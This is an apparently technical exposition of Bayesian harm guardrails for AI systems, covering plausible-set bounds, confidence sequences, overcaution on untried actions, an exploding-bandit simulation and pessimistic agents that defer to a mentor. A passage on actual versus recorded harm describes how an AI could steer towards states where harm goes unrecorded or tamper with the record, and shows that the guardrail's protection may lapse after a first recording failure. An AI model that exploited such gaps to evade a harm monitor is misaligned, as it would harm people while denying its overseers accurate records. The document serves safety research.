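Ville's inequality is usually slightly looser than this. Ramdas and colleagues explain that a process observed in discrete steps tends to jump past the threshold instead of landing on it, which makes the true probability of crossing somewhat smaller than the bound. They still consider the inequality quite tight in practice.

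### A weak bound on harm

A bound on harm follows from the floor by multiplying and dividing. Write $w_i$ for the posterior of theory $i$ and $h_i$ for its harm probability in the current context. While the floor holds,

$$h_{i^*} \;=\; \frac{w_{i^*}\,h_{i^*}}{w_{i^*}} \;\le\; \frac{w_{i^*}\,h_{i^*}}{\delta P(i^*)} \;\le\; \sup_i \frac{w_i\,h_i}{\delta P(i^*)}.$$

The last step holds because the supremum is over a set of theories that includes the true one. This is Proposition 4.3. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds at every time and in every context.

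The denominator makes the bound loose. In the ward example, if T is true, its prior is 0.02 and the denominator is $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. The highest product of posterior and harm probability is T's 0.0045, so the bound is 4.5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

More data may not tighten the bound. With a prior of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the denominator is 0.0005. Even if the data have raised the true theory's posterior almost to 1, the bound is at least about 2,000 times the true probability of harm. It therefore exceeds 1 for any action with a true risk above about one in 2,000. An action can fall below a rejection threshold of 0.01 only if its true risk is below about five in a million.

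### The plausible set

The floor is more useful for deciding which theories to consult. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior, from most to least probable, and write $i^n$ for the theory in place $n$. The plausible set is

$$I^\alpha = \Big\{\, i^n : P(i^n \mid z_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \alpha \sum_{m \le n} P(i^m \mid z_{1:t}) \Big\}.$$

A theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least $\alpha$ times the combined posterior of that theory and all the theories ranked above it. The table applies this rule to five theories, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

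| Rank | Posterior | Running total | Share of running total | Plausible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | yes |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.101 | yes |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.073 | no |
| 5 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.040 | no |

The third theory is in the plausible set even though its posterior is below 0.1, because the rule ignores the probability of lower-ranked theories. A plain cut-off at 0.1 would exclude it, and with very many theories might exclude all of them. The plausible set is never empty, because the top theory's share of its own running total is always 1.

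The share never increases down the ranking, because posteriors can only fall and the running total can only rise. A search can therefore stop at the first theory that doesn't qualify. The set is also finite, because each qualifying theory after the first raises the running total by a factor of at least $1/(1-\alpha)$, and the total can't exceed 1. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the top theory has half the posterior, the set contains at most seven theories.

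The definition comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, who used it to imitate a person's choices. Their program considers several models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model gives it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do. A cautious guardrail instead uses the highest probability of harm that any plausible model gives. Cohen and colleagues trace the idea of consulting only well-supported models to an earlier pessimistic agent by Cohen and Hutter.

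### The strong bound

Suppose that $\alpha$ is below $\delta P(i^*)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true theory's posterior is always at least $\delta P(i^*)$, and therefore above $\alpha$. No running total exceeds 1, so the posterior is always a large enough share of the running total for the true theory to be in the plausible set. This is Proposition 4.4. The paper's proof considers each time separately, but the lower bound on the posterior holds at all times simultaneously, so the true theory stays in the set throughout.

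Proposition 4.5 follows at once. While the true theory is in the set, its harm probability $h_{i^*}$ can't exceed the highest one in the set:

$$h_{i^*} \;\le\; \max_{i \in I^\alpha} h_i.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the bound holds at all times and in all contexts. Whether it holds depends only on the true theory's posterior, so an AI system can't raise the failure probability by proposing unusual actions. The same $\delta$ covers several kinds of harm at once if the guardrail estimates each from the same plausible set.

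To choose $\alpha$, an operator needs a lower limit on the prior of the true theory. If that limit is 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0005. If the true theory might take 30 bits to write down and has a prior of $2^{-30}$, $\alpha$ must be below about $5 \times 10^{-11}$. This smaller $\alpha$ includes many more theories and makes refusals more common. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below the true model's prior and note that users will have to estimate that prior.

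On the ward, any of the three theories could be true, and the smallest prior is 0.02, for T. For a failure probability of $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.001. After one positive blood test, T has a posterior of 0.005, so it counts as plausible and the guardrail blocks the drug. An operator who accepted a failure probability of 0.3 could set $\alpha$ at 0.0055, which would exclude T, and the guardrail would then allow the drug.

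The guarantee can fail on the ward. Suppose that T is true, $\alpha$ is 0.00095, and repeated blood tests are independent for a given illness. The first two tests are both positive with probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. If that happens, T's posterior is about 0.0009, so T drops out of the plausible set. The worst-case estimate then falls to 0.002 for a patient whose real risk is 0.9. If the next test is negative, T's posterior rises to 0.002 and T returns to the set, but by then the patient may have had the drug.

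### Confidence sequences

A *confidence sequence* is a series of sets that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value. An ordinary confidence set guarantees its stated probability of containing the true value only at a sample size fixed in advance. The guarantee fails when researchers keep looking at the data and stop when they like the result. Ramdas and colleagues cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56 per cent admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after checking if the results were significant.

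A guardrail has a similar problem, because an AI system that can propose an action at any time might wait until the plausible set happens to omit the true theory. Even if the set contains the true theory with probability 95 per cent at each separate time, it could be almost certain that the set will omit the theory at some point. A confidence sequence limits the probability that this ever happens.

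Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, build one from the ratio of prior to posterior. They prove that this ratio is a martingale at the true value and apply Ville's inequality, which is the argument behind Proposition 4.2. In the notation used here, their set is

$$\Big\{\, i : \frac{P(i)}{P(i \mid z_{1:t})} < \frac{1}{\delta} \Big\}.$$

One example is an urn with 650 green and 350 red balls. Each draw changes what is left, so the draws are not independent. In a simulated run, 61 draws were enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that most of the balls were green.

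Whether a theory belongs to their set depends on the ratio of its posterior to its own prior. A guardrail that took the maximum over this set would have the same failure probability $\delta$, and the operator wouldn't need to estimate the true theory's prior. But before any data arrive, the set contains every theory on the list, however far-fetched. A theory is removed only when its likelihood is at most $\delta$ times the prior-weighted average likelihood, so a theory with a tiny prior stays in the set if it fits the data well. The plausible set of Bengio and colleagues can exclude such theories from the start, provided that the true theory isn't one of them.

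Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also clarify that $\delta$ is a probability over the data that the true value might generate, not a degree of belief. Their guarantee holds for any prior that gives every value some weight, as long as the prior is chosen before the data are seen. A poor prior makes the sets wider but leaves the failure probability unchanged. The strong bound has the same property once $\alpha$ is low enough. So $\delta$ remains a valid limit even if the prior weights don't match any real frequencies, whereas the calibration of the posterior average depends on that match.

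They also show that one may keep only the values that have been in every set so far. Doing the same in a guardrail would shrink the plausible set and reduce overcaution without raising $\delta$, since the guarantee already requires the true theory to be in every set. On the ward, however, it would make the failure after two positive tests permanent, because T could never return to the set.

### What an operator gets

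Proposition 4.5 bounds the risk of each action, but an operator cares about the risk over a whole period of use. Suppose that the guardrail accepts $T$ actions in that period, and that the true theory gives the actual probability of harm from each one. Harm can happen in two ways.

The guardrail can accept an action whose true probability of harm is above the rejection threshold $C$ only if its estimate for that action is too low. The probability that this ever happens is at most $\delta$.

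Alternatively, harm may follow from an accepted action whose true probability of harm is at most $C$. This has a probability of at most $C$ for each action, and so at most $TC$ in total. Adding the two gives

$$P(\text{any harm in } T \text{ accepted actions}) \;\le\; TC + \delta.$$

The operator pays $\delta$ once, however long the system runs, while $C$ accumulates with each accepted action.

| Accepted actions $T$ | Rejection threshold $C$ | Failure probability $\delta$ | $TC + \delta$ |
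|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.011 |

A threshold that is strict enough for a hundred actions is too lenient for ten thousand. The term $TC$ is slightly pessimistic and can be replaced by $1-(1-C)^T$, but the two are almost equal when $TC$ is small, and both allow a high probability of harm when it is large. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each action in their simulation had a harm probability of 0.1, an episode of 25 actions would end in an explosion with probability about 0.93. Even their comparison guardrail that has access to the true theory allows many explosions at $C = 0.1$, because small risks add up over many actions even when each is known exactly.

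Both terms must be tiny when the harm is a catastrophe. If a developer wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe over a million accepted actions, and divides this equally between the two terms, then $\delta$ is $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and $C$ is $5 \times 10^{-13}$. The guardrail must refuse any action if even one plausible theory puts its chance of causing a catastrophe above five in ten trillion. If the true theory has a prior of 0.01, $\alpha$ must be below $5 \times 10^{-9}$, so theories with very little support still count as plausible. The limit on the total risk can't be smaller than either term, so with $\delta$ at 0.05 it is at least 5 per cent, even if $C$ is zero.

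The risk under $C$ is spread over separate actions, and an operator who sees harm can stop. A failure under $\delta$, by contrast, may remove the true theory from the plausible set for a long time, or forever, as it could in the example with zeros and ones if $\alpha$ were slightly higher. During that time the guardrail may underestimate the risk of one action after another. If many copies of an AI system share one guardrail and one stream of data, they share this failure too. If a thousand guardrails learn separately, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as $1{,}000\,\delta$.

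### Harm as it occurs and harm as recorded

The sequential bound also helps with the two theories in which $H$ means actual harm ($\tau^*$) and recorded harm ($\tau^\dagger$), respectively. If some unusual states of the world make the record wrong, an AI system can exploit the difference by steering towards those states, so that harm goes unrecorded.

Accurate records can't change the odds between $\tau^*$ and $\tau^\dagger$. If $\tau^*$ has a prior of 0.01 and $\tau^\dagger$ a prior of 0.03, $\tau^\dagger$ remains three times as probable. But Proposition 4.4 doesn't require $\tau^*$ to be the more probable theory. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.0004$, there is a probability of at least 0.95 that both theories stay plausible until the first recording failure. One $\delta$ covers both because their posteriors stay in proportion until then.

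Suppose that people count tampering with the record as harm, and that $\tau^*$ reflects this. An action that would probably disable the record then has a high probability of harm under $\tau^*$. The worst-case estimate is at least as high, so the guardrail blocks the action even if $\tau^\dagger$ predicts no recorded harm. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a system with this guardrail could try to avoid a first instance of tampering, whenever the opportunity arises.

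The protection may end with the first recording failure. Suppose that $\tau^*$ has a posterior of 0.2 when a severe reaction goes unrecorded. If $\tau^*$ gave this blank entry a probability of 0.001 and all the other theories gave it a probability close to 1, the posterior of $\tau^*$ falls to about 0.00025. That is below $\alpha$, so $\tau^*$ leaves the plausible set, and the guardrail may no longer block further tampering. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because $\tau^*$ stopped generating the data when the record failed. An accidental sensor fault would have the same effect, and the guardrail couldn't prevent it by refusing actions, because no action caused it.

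All this assumes that the list includes a theory about actual harm and that someone can obtain its predictions. In a forum post introducing the paper by Bengio and colleagues, a co-author agreed that building the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The co-author also accepted that reliable harm estimates may require solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even where human observers or their instruments would be fooled.

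## The plausibility threshold and overcaution

The strong bound holds only if the operator sets the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ low enough, but a low $\alpha$ can lead to overcaution. Lowering $\alpha$ can add theories to the plausible set but never removes any, so the worst-case estimate stays the same or rises. On the ward, after one positive blood test, the estimate rises in two steps as $\alpha$ falls.

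| Plausibility threshold $\alpha$ | Theories consulted | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| above about 0.095 | A | 0.001 |
| between 0.005 and about 0.095 | A and B | 0.002 |
| 0.005 or below | A, B and T | 0.9 |

With a rejection threshold of 0.01, only the second step changes the guardrail's decision. The guardrail allows the drug at $\alpha = 0.0051$ and rejects it at $\alpha = 0.005$.

### The size of the plausible set

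A low $\alpha$ does not necessarily mean consulting a huge number of theories. Suppose that the set has $N$ members and that the most probable theory has posterior $p_1$. The argument by which Bengio and colleagues show that the set is finite also limits its size:

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{N-1} p_1 \;\le\; 1.$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and $p_1$ is 0.2, the set has at most 161 members, even if the full list of theories is infinite.

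A direct count gives a lower limit. Let $S$ be the combined posterior of the set. Each member has a posterior of at least $\alpha S$, and the top theory has $p_1$, which is at least $p_1 S$. Adding these up gives $S \ge p_1 S + (N-1)\alpha S$, and therefore

$$N \;\le\; 1 + \frac{1-p_1}{\alpha}.$$

This is 81 in the example. One theory with a posterior of 0.2 and eighty with 0.01 each would reach it exactly.

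The limit is less reassuring at the values of $\alpha$ that the guarantee may require. If the true theory takes 30 bits to write down and $\delta = 0.05$, then $\alpha$ is about $5 \times 10^{-11}$ and the limit is about 17 billion theories. Even a short list can cause overcaution, because the estimate is a maximum, so a single pessimistic theory determines it.

### Actions that nobody has tried

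If the prior halves with each bit of description, a true theory of $K$ bits has a prior of $2^{-K}$, so $\alpha$ must be below $\delta\,2^{-K}$. A rival theory might copy the true one but add that a certain drug, which no patient has taken, always causes a severe reaction. If this exception takes $k$ extra bits, the rival's prior is $2^{-(K+k)}$. The two theories give every observation the same probability until someone takes the drug, so the rival's posterior stays at $2^{-k}$ times that of the true theory.

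Suppose that the true theory has reached a posterior of one half. The rival's posterior is then $2^{-(k+1)}$. Any theory with a posterior of at least $\alpha$ is in the plausible set, so if $\alpha$ is just below $\delta\,2^{-K}$, the rival is in the set whenever

$$2^{-(k+1)} \ge \delta\,2^{-K}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad k \;\le\; K + \log_2(1/\delta) - 1.$$

For $K = 30$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this allows exceptions of up to 33 bits, which is longer than the true theory. Picking out one of a hospital's 8,000 drugs takes 13 bits. If another 7 bits are enough to express that the drug is harmful, $k$ is 20, which is well within the limit, so the rival is in the set. The worst-case estimate for the drug is then 1. Every other untried drug has a rival of its own, so the guardrail refuses them all.

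The problem gets worse as the true theory gets longer. A true theory of a million bits would let in exceptions of about a million bits. That is enough for about 20,000 words of plain text, which covers any action a person could describe in a sentence.

Data about other drugs can't remove the rival from the set, and may add it. The 20-bit rival has a prior of $2^{-50}$, far below $\alpha$. Data about other drugs that support the true theory support the rival equally, so both posteriors rise together. The rival is certain to be in the set once the true theory's posterior passes about 0.00005. Only giving a patient the drug could distinguish the two theories, and the guardrail prevents that.

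Giving the drug once would not settle whether it is safe either, because a theory of sequential data can predict that the drug is safe until its $n$th use and harmful then. A standard code for whole numbers writes $n$ in $2\lfloor \log_2 n \rfloor + 1$ bits. Specifying the drug and the harm already takes 20 bits, which leaves 13, enough for any $n$ up to 127. Each of the first 127 uses therefore has a rival theory that predicts harm on that use. Cohen and colleagues describe the same pattern as an extreme case for their imitation learner, in which many models each differ from the true one at a single, different step, so the data exclude them one at a time and the true model's posterior rises very slowly. If nobody records harm, no number of uses can exclude a theory that differs from the true one only in its harm probabilities.

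Such rivals have little effect on a posterior average. If the true theory and all others except one rival give the drug no chance of doing harm, that rival adds only its own posterior to the average. The table assumes $K = 30$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a posterior of one half for the true theory.

| Extra bits $k$ | Rival's posterior, and so the average | Worst-case estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.016 | 1 |
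| 10 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 1 |
| 33 | 0.00000000006 | 1 |
| 40 | 0.0000000000005 | 0 |

At a rejection threshold of 0.01, a guardrail that averages would refuse the drug only if the exception took 5 bits or fewer. This advantage shrinks at lower thresholds. When the harm is a catastrophe and $C$ is $5 \times 10^{-13}$, as in the earlier calculation for a million actions, the averaging guardrail refuses at any $k$ up to 39, which makes it nearly as cautious as one that uses the maximum.

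The rival may be right, since some untried drugs are dangerous and the data can't show which. Still, the guarantee does not require the guardrail to use it. An operator who sets $\alpha$ just below $\delta\,2^{-30}$ has assumed that the true theory takes at most 30 bits, and the rival takes 50. The operator could therefore drop every theory longer than 30 bits from the plausible set without losing the true one, and the bound would hold with the same failure probability.

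This repair works well only if the assumed length is close to the actual one. Suppose the true theory takes 30 bits, but the operator, not knowing this, allows for 60 to be safe. The operator then keeps rival theories up to 30 bits longer than the true one, including the one about the drug. Bengio lists overcaution first among the open questions in his August 2024 post, asking how to avoid underestimating the probability of harm without massively overestimating it.

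### Raising the true theory's weight first

Cohen and colleagues suggest a way to make a larger $\alpha$ safe. Their program could first observe the person it imitates for a number of steps, then use the resulting posterior as a new prior. If many of the models predict wrongly during those steps, the true model's weight rises quickly, and $\alpha$ can rise with it.

For the guardrail, suppose that after an initial period of observation the operator can assume that the true theory has a posterior of at least a quarter. With $\delta = 0.05$, $\alpha$ then only has to be below 0.0125, whatever the length of the true theory. If the true theory's posterior is in fact one half, a rival needs a posterior of at least $\alpha$ to qualify and so can have no more than 5 extra bits, which rules out the 20-bit rival by a wide margin.

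The argument's weakness is its assumption of a quarter, because the operator can see that some theory has a high posterior but not whether that theory is true. If T is true on the ward, a positive blood test lowers T's posterior to 0.005 and raises A's to 0.90, and a guardrail with $\alpha = 0.0125$ would exclude T from then on. Cohen and colleagues present their argument as informal and as working in some circumstances.

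### A threshold relative to each theory's own prior

The rule based on the work of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, which keeps a theory while its posterior is above $\delta$ times its prior, doesn't require a guess at the true theory's prior. *The E-measure* (2026) uses sets of the same form in a more general theory of evidence. An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value is at most 1 on average, so it is unlikely to be large. The ratio of a theory's prior to its posterior is one example. For each possible decision, the paper keeps the consequences whose e-value is below a limit, and it bounds the probability that the true consequence is left out for at least one decision. The guardrail also needs a bound that covers every action at once.

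On the ward, the prior-relative rule with $\delta = 0.05$ removes a theory when its prior is at least 20 times its posterior. After one positive test, the ratio of prior to posterior is 4 for both B and T, so the rule keeps them. After two positive tests, the ratio is 22 and the rule removes both, whereas the absolute threshold of 0.00095 would remove only T.

The rule is much worse for untried actions. The rival's prior and posterior are both $2^{-k}$ times those of the true theory, so the two theories have the same ratio of posterior to prior, whatever $k$ is. If the true theory is in the set, so is every copy of it with an untested exception, however long the exception. The set may then be infinite, and the harm estimate is 1 for any untried action that the language can describe.

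Both rules can be combined with a limit on theory length. The table shows which rival theories are certain to qualify when the true theory is 30 bits long, its posterior is one half, and $\delta = 0.05$.

| Rule | Assumption about the true theory | Extra bits a rival may have |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ just below $\delta\,2^{-30}$ | at most 30 bits | up to 33 |
| $\alpha$ just below $\delta\,2^{-60}$ | at most 60 bits | up to 63 |
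| $\alpha$ just below $\delta\,2^{-60}$, longer theories dropped | at most 60 bits | up to 30 |
| Posterior above $\delta$ times own prior | none | any number |
| Posterior above $\delta$ times own prior, longer theories dropped | at most 60 bits | up to 30 |

Once theories longer than 60 bits are dropped, the prior-relative rule is the stricter of the two, because its threshold for a theory shorter than 60 bits is higher than $\delta\,2^{-60}$. It can therefore remove short theories that fit the data badly without weakening the guarantee.

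### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues use a slot-machine simulation, which they call an exploding bandit, to show the effect of the choice of $\alpha$ when a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly. Each of the ten arms has a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and each reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

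There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible hidden lists, and each is a theory with a prior of 1/1,024. Every reward is evidence about the hidden list, so pulling one arm also provides information about the others. The agent is more likely to pick arms with higher expected reward under its posterior, and it picks an arm about 2.7 times as often as one whose expected reward is two units lower. Because its preferences change as it learns, the data are not i.i.d.

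Bengio and colleagues set the reward limit for an explosion at the average reward of the best arm, so pulling that arm causes an explosion half the time. An episode without an explosion ends after 25 pulls, or earlier if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The normal distribution gives the true risk of the other arms.

| Average reward below that of the best arm | Probability of explosion per pull | Probability over 25 pulls |
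|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.0013 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 |

Bengio and colleagues tested four kinds of guardrail over 10,000 episodes at various rejection thresholds $C$. The first uses the worst-case estimate, at several values of $\alpha$. The second uses the product rule from the i.i.d. result, although the data are not i.i.d. and two hidden lists can sometimes predict the same rewards. The third uses the posterior average. The fourth uses the true theory, which shows what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge.

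| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | none at small $C$, moderately many at $C = 0.1$ | the standard for comparison |
| Posterior average | none at small $C$, slightly more than with the true theory at larger $C$ | somewhat lower than with the true theory at larger $C$ |
| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 1 | many, often early | low |
| Worst case, middling $\alpha$ | similar to the average | similar to the average |
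| Worst case, $\alpha$ near 0 | few, even at larger $C$ | low |
| Product rule | few, as with a low $\alpha$ | low |

The risks per pull explain the first row. At $C = 0.1$, the cheating guardrail allows any arm at least two units below the best, and 25 pulls of such an arm can have a 44 per cent chance of an explosion. At $C = 0.01$, the chance is at most about 3 per cent.

When the threshold $\alpha$ is near 1, the set contains a single theory. This is bad for both safety and reward, since an agent that explodes early earns little. At the start of an episode, all 1,024 theories are equally probable, so their ranking is arbitrary. The $n$th theory has a share of $1/n$ of the running total, so the set contains only the first $1/\alpha$ theories. Even at $\alpha = 0.1$, the guardrail uses only ten of the 1,024 theories to evaluate the first pull.

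A threshold near 0 admits theories under which nearly every arm is dangerous. The most extreme is that all ten features add to the reward. Suppose the limit is 4 and an arm has five features, only two of which add to the reward. Its true probability of exploding is 0.023, but under the theory that all features add to the reward, it is 0.84. A few pulls usually refute so extreme a theory, but one that is wrong about only a single feature lasts much longer. If the agent pulls all arms equally often, the evidence against this second theory grows by about a quarter of a nat per pull. The theory would fall below $\alpha = 0.0001$ after about 37 pulls, but the episode ends after 25. If the theory adds one unit to an arm's average reward, it can raise the estimated probability of exploding from 0.023 to 0.16, and at $C = 0.1$ the guardrail rejects the arm.

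The strong bound applies only if $\alpha$ is below $\delta/1{,}024$. Bengio and colleagues note that, for a given $\alpha$, the estimate must be at least as high as the true probability with a frequency of at least $1 - 1{,}024\,\alpha$, which is about 0.90 for $\alpha = 0.0001$. For any $\alpha$ above 1/1,024, this lower limit is negative, so the guarantee is empty. Middling thresholds do well in the simulation, but there is no theorem to support that result unless they are below about a thousandth.

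To see how the estimates behave without a guarantee, Bengio and colleagues also ran 10,000 episodes in which the agent pulled arms at random and neither rejections nor explosions ended an episode. At large $\alpha$, the estimate was high enough much more often than the bound requires. But for the most dangerous arm, whose true probability of exploding is always 0.5, a large $\alpha$ usually gave an estimate that was too low. A likely reason is that this arm is singled out because its features match the hidden list unusually well, while a typical theory predicts a less unusual match. Estimates that are high enough for most actions can therefore still be too low for the most dangerous ones.

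The simulation doesn't test the problem of untried actions. The true theory is always among the candidates, all theories have the same length, and no theory makes an exception for a single arm. Overcaution in the simulation comes from the short episodes, and more pulls would reduce it. But more data on other drugs would not reduce overcaution about an untried drug if a rival theory makes an exception for that drug alone.

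### Who should choose α

$\alpha$ must be below $\delta$, the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, times the lowest prior that the true theory might have. Choosing $\delta$ is a judgement about acceptable risk, so the people who would bear the harm have a claim to make it. Estimating the prior is a technical judgement about the list of theories and the language that describes them. Publishing only $\alpha$ hides both judgements. For example, an $\alpha$ of 0.0005 could mean a 5 per cent chance of failure if the true theory's prior is 0.01, or a 50 per cent chance if it is 0.001.

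Cohen and colleagues say they can't offer general guidance on the technical question because the answer depends entirely on the prior. In their own simulation, a program with a list of 531,441 models learns to recommend restaurants, and they set $\alpha$ at $10^{-14}$. If the models have equal priors, $\alpha$ is eight orders of magnitude below the true model's prior, and the probability of ever losing the true model is at most about five in a billion.

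In the description-length argument, making $\delta$ much stricter adds relatively little overcaution, because $\delta$ appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing it from 0.05 to one in a million raises the longest exception from 33 bits to 48, while allowing for a 60-bit theory instead of a 30-bit one raises it from 33 bits to 63. If the true theory is long, uncertainty about its length causes far more overcaution than a strict $\delta$ does. Where a program can ask a person for help, however, a low $\alpha$ may lead it to ask much more often. Cohen and colleagues' limit on the amount of asking grows in proportion to $\alpha^{-3}$, so dividing $\alpha$ by ten multiplies the limit by a thousand.

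The stakes should also limit how large $\delta$ can be. Cohen and colleagues observe that people keep the probability of most truly devastating events well below 1 per cent. An increase from one in a billion to 1 per cent should therefore worry us much more than an increase from 1 to 2 per cent. So a $\delta$ of 1 per cent may be fine for a harm that already occurs in one case in ten, but it is far too high if careful people, acting without the AI system, would run a risk of one in a billion.

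An operator can use different thresholds for different harms, similar to Hill's stakes-dependent sets. The hospital could accept a failure probability of 0.3 for rashes, with $\alpha$ at 0.0055, and 0.05 for severe reactions, with $\alpha$ below 0.001. After one positive test, it would then consult T about severe reactions but not about rashes. The strong bound holds for each kind of harm with its own $\delta$. Because the sets are nested, if the larger set excludes the true theory, the smaller one does too. The probability that either bound ever fails is therefore at most 0.3.

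Bengio and colleagues (2026) also treat the tolerable level of harm as a parameter set outside the theory. In their paper, $\alpha$ is the guardrail's log-odds limit, which has the same role as the rejection threshold $C$.

The operator must choose the plausibility threshold $\alpha$ before seeing the data. *The E-measure* also gives a post-hoc form of its bound for levels chosen after seeing the data, but the strong bound for the guardrail assumes a fixed $\alpha$. An operator who could change $\alpha$ for each proposal could exclude the very theory that was blocking that proposal.

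## Asking a mentor to limit overcaution

A guardrail that blocks every untried action never gets evidence about which ones are safe. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could limit this overcaution, but they prove no results about mentors.

On the ward, a senior doctor could take over whenever the guardrail refuses a drug. The patient would still be treated, so overcaution would take up the doctor's time instead of harming the patient's health. If the doctor gave the drug and all went well, the result would rule out any theory that predicted certain harm from that dose. But with 8,000 drugs and a rival theory for each of a drug's first 127 uses, the doctor would have to give about a million doses to rule them all out.

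### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Bengio and colleagues take the idea from Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent is an idealised reinforcement learner with a countable list of theories about its environment and another of models of its mentor. Each list contains the truth with a positive prior. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. At each step, the agent does the following:

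1. It ranks the theories by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined posterior exceeds a chosen number $\beta$.
2. It finds the plan with the highest worst-case value, which is the lowest expected reward that any of these theories gives. Call this value $Y$.
3. It draws one theory and one mentor model at random, according to their posteriors, and calculates the expected reward $X$ from letting that mentor act in that world.
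4. It hands the decision to the mentor if $X$ exceeds $Y$ by more than a random positive amount, or if $Y$ is zero. Otherwise it follows its own plan.

A higher $\beta$ makes the agent more pessimistic. On the ward after one positive test, the agent includes theories A and B at $\beta = 0.95$, but it includes T only when $\beta$ is at least 0.995. Suppose the random amount in the fourth step is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. If $X$ is 0.8 and $Y$ is 0.5, the agent hands over to the mentor with probability 0.15.

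### Why the agent respects precedent

Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, provided that a program can recognise $E$ within the computing limits that apply to the theories. Let $\tau_E$ be a copy of the true theory with one change: once $E$ happens, reward is zero forever. The theorem states that

$$P(\text{the agent ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{P(\tau_E)},$$

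where $P(\tau_E)$ is the prior of the altered copy. The mentor may still cause $E$.

The proof has four steps:

1. Until $E$ happens, $\tau_E$ and the true theory give every observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays constant.
2. By the martingale argument used for the sequential bound, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at most $\delta$ of ever falling to $\delta$ times its prior. While $E$ has not happened, the same holds for $\tau_E$.
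3. The agent must consult any theory whose posterior is above $1-\beta$, because the other theories can't add up to more than $\beta$ without it.
4. While the agent consults $\tau_E$, any plan that causes $E$ immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses a plan with a positive value, or hands over to the mentor if there is none.

Setting $1-\beta$ equal to $\delta P(\tau_E)$ thus limits the failure probability to $\delta$. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent or think of it in advance. A single $\delta$ also covers every event whose altered copy has a prior at least as high, because failure depends only on the true theory's posterior.

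The altered copy $\tau_E$ is the same kind of theory that made the guardrail block untried drugs. Here it provides the safety guarantee, and the mentor keeps the agent from getting stuck. But the theorem doesn't require $E$ to be bad, so the agent also leaves harmless new things to the mentor.

Suppose the true theory takes 30 bits, the exception takes 20 and $\delta$ is 0.05. Then $1-\beta$ is about $4 \times 10^{-17}$. Once the true theory's posterior reaches one half, the agent considers every altered copy of it whose exception takes up to 53 bits. One such exception is "reward is zero from step $n$ onwards". If 7 bits express the change in reward and the rest encode $n$, every $n$ up to about 8 million fits. At each of those steps, one of these theories predicts zero reward whatever the agent does, so the agent hands control to the mentor.

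Letting the mentor act for a while at the start, as Cohen and Hutter suggest, would help here too. If the operator could then rely on the true theory having a weight of at least a quarter, the figure of 8 million would fall to about 500.

### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter also prove that, with probability 1, the expected future reward of the agent's policy becomes at least as high as the mentor's or comes arbitrarily close to it. They prove that the probability of the agent handing over to the mentor tends to zero.

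Roughly, if some plausible theory and mentor model predict more reward from the mentor than from the agent's own plan, the agent keeps handing control to the mentor from time to time. It then observes what the mentor achieves, and either the prediction proves false or the agent learns to do as well. Once the mentor no longer seems likely to earn much more reward, the agent has little reason to hand over control.

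The comparison with the mentor starts from the agent's current situation. If the agent has already made an irreversible mistake, even the mentor might do poorly from there, so matching the mentor may still leave the agent doing poorly.

Neither result gives a time by which it takes effect. Cohen and Hutter explain that total lost reward (regret) can't be bounded in general environments, because some contain traps, where a single action permanently rules out good results. They cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that does bound regret in environments with traps, but it requires an expert mentor and a finite list of models that includes the true one.

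*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. In the standard model of online learning, for instance, actions have no permanent effect. The paper looks for conditions under which a learner that can ask a supervisor for help is guaranteed to avoid irreparable harm.

### Imitating only where the models agree

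Cohen and colleagues obtain bounds for a finite number of steps in their work on imitation. Their program only imitates a human demonstrator and has no reward to maximise. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns to that action, and asks the demonstrator to act with the remaining probability, $\theta$. It learns about the demonstrator only from the demonstrator's own actions.

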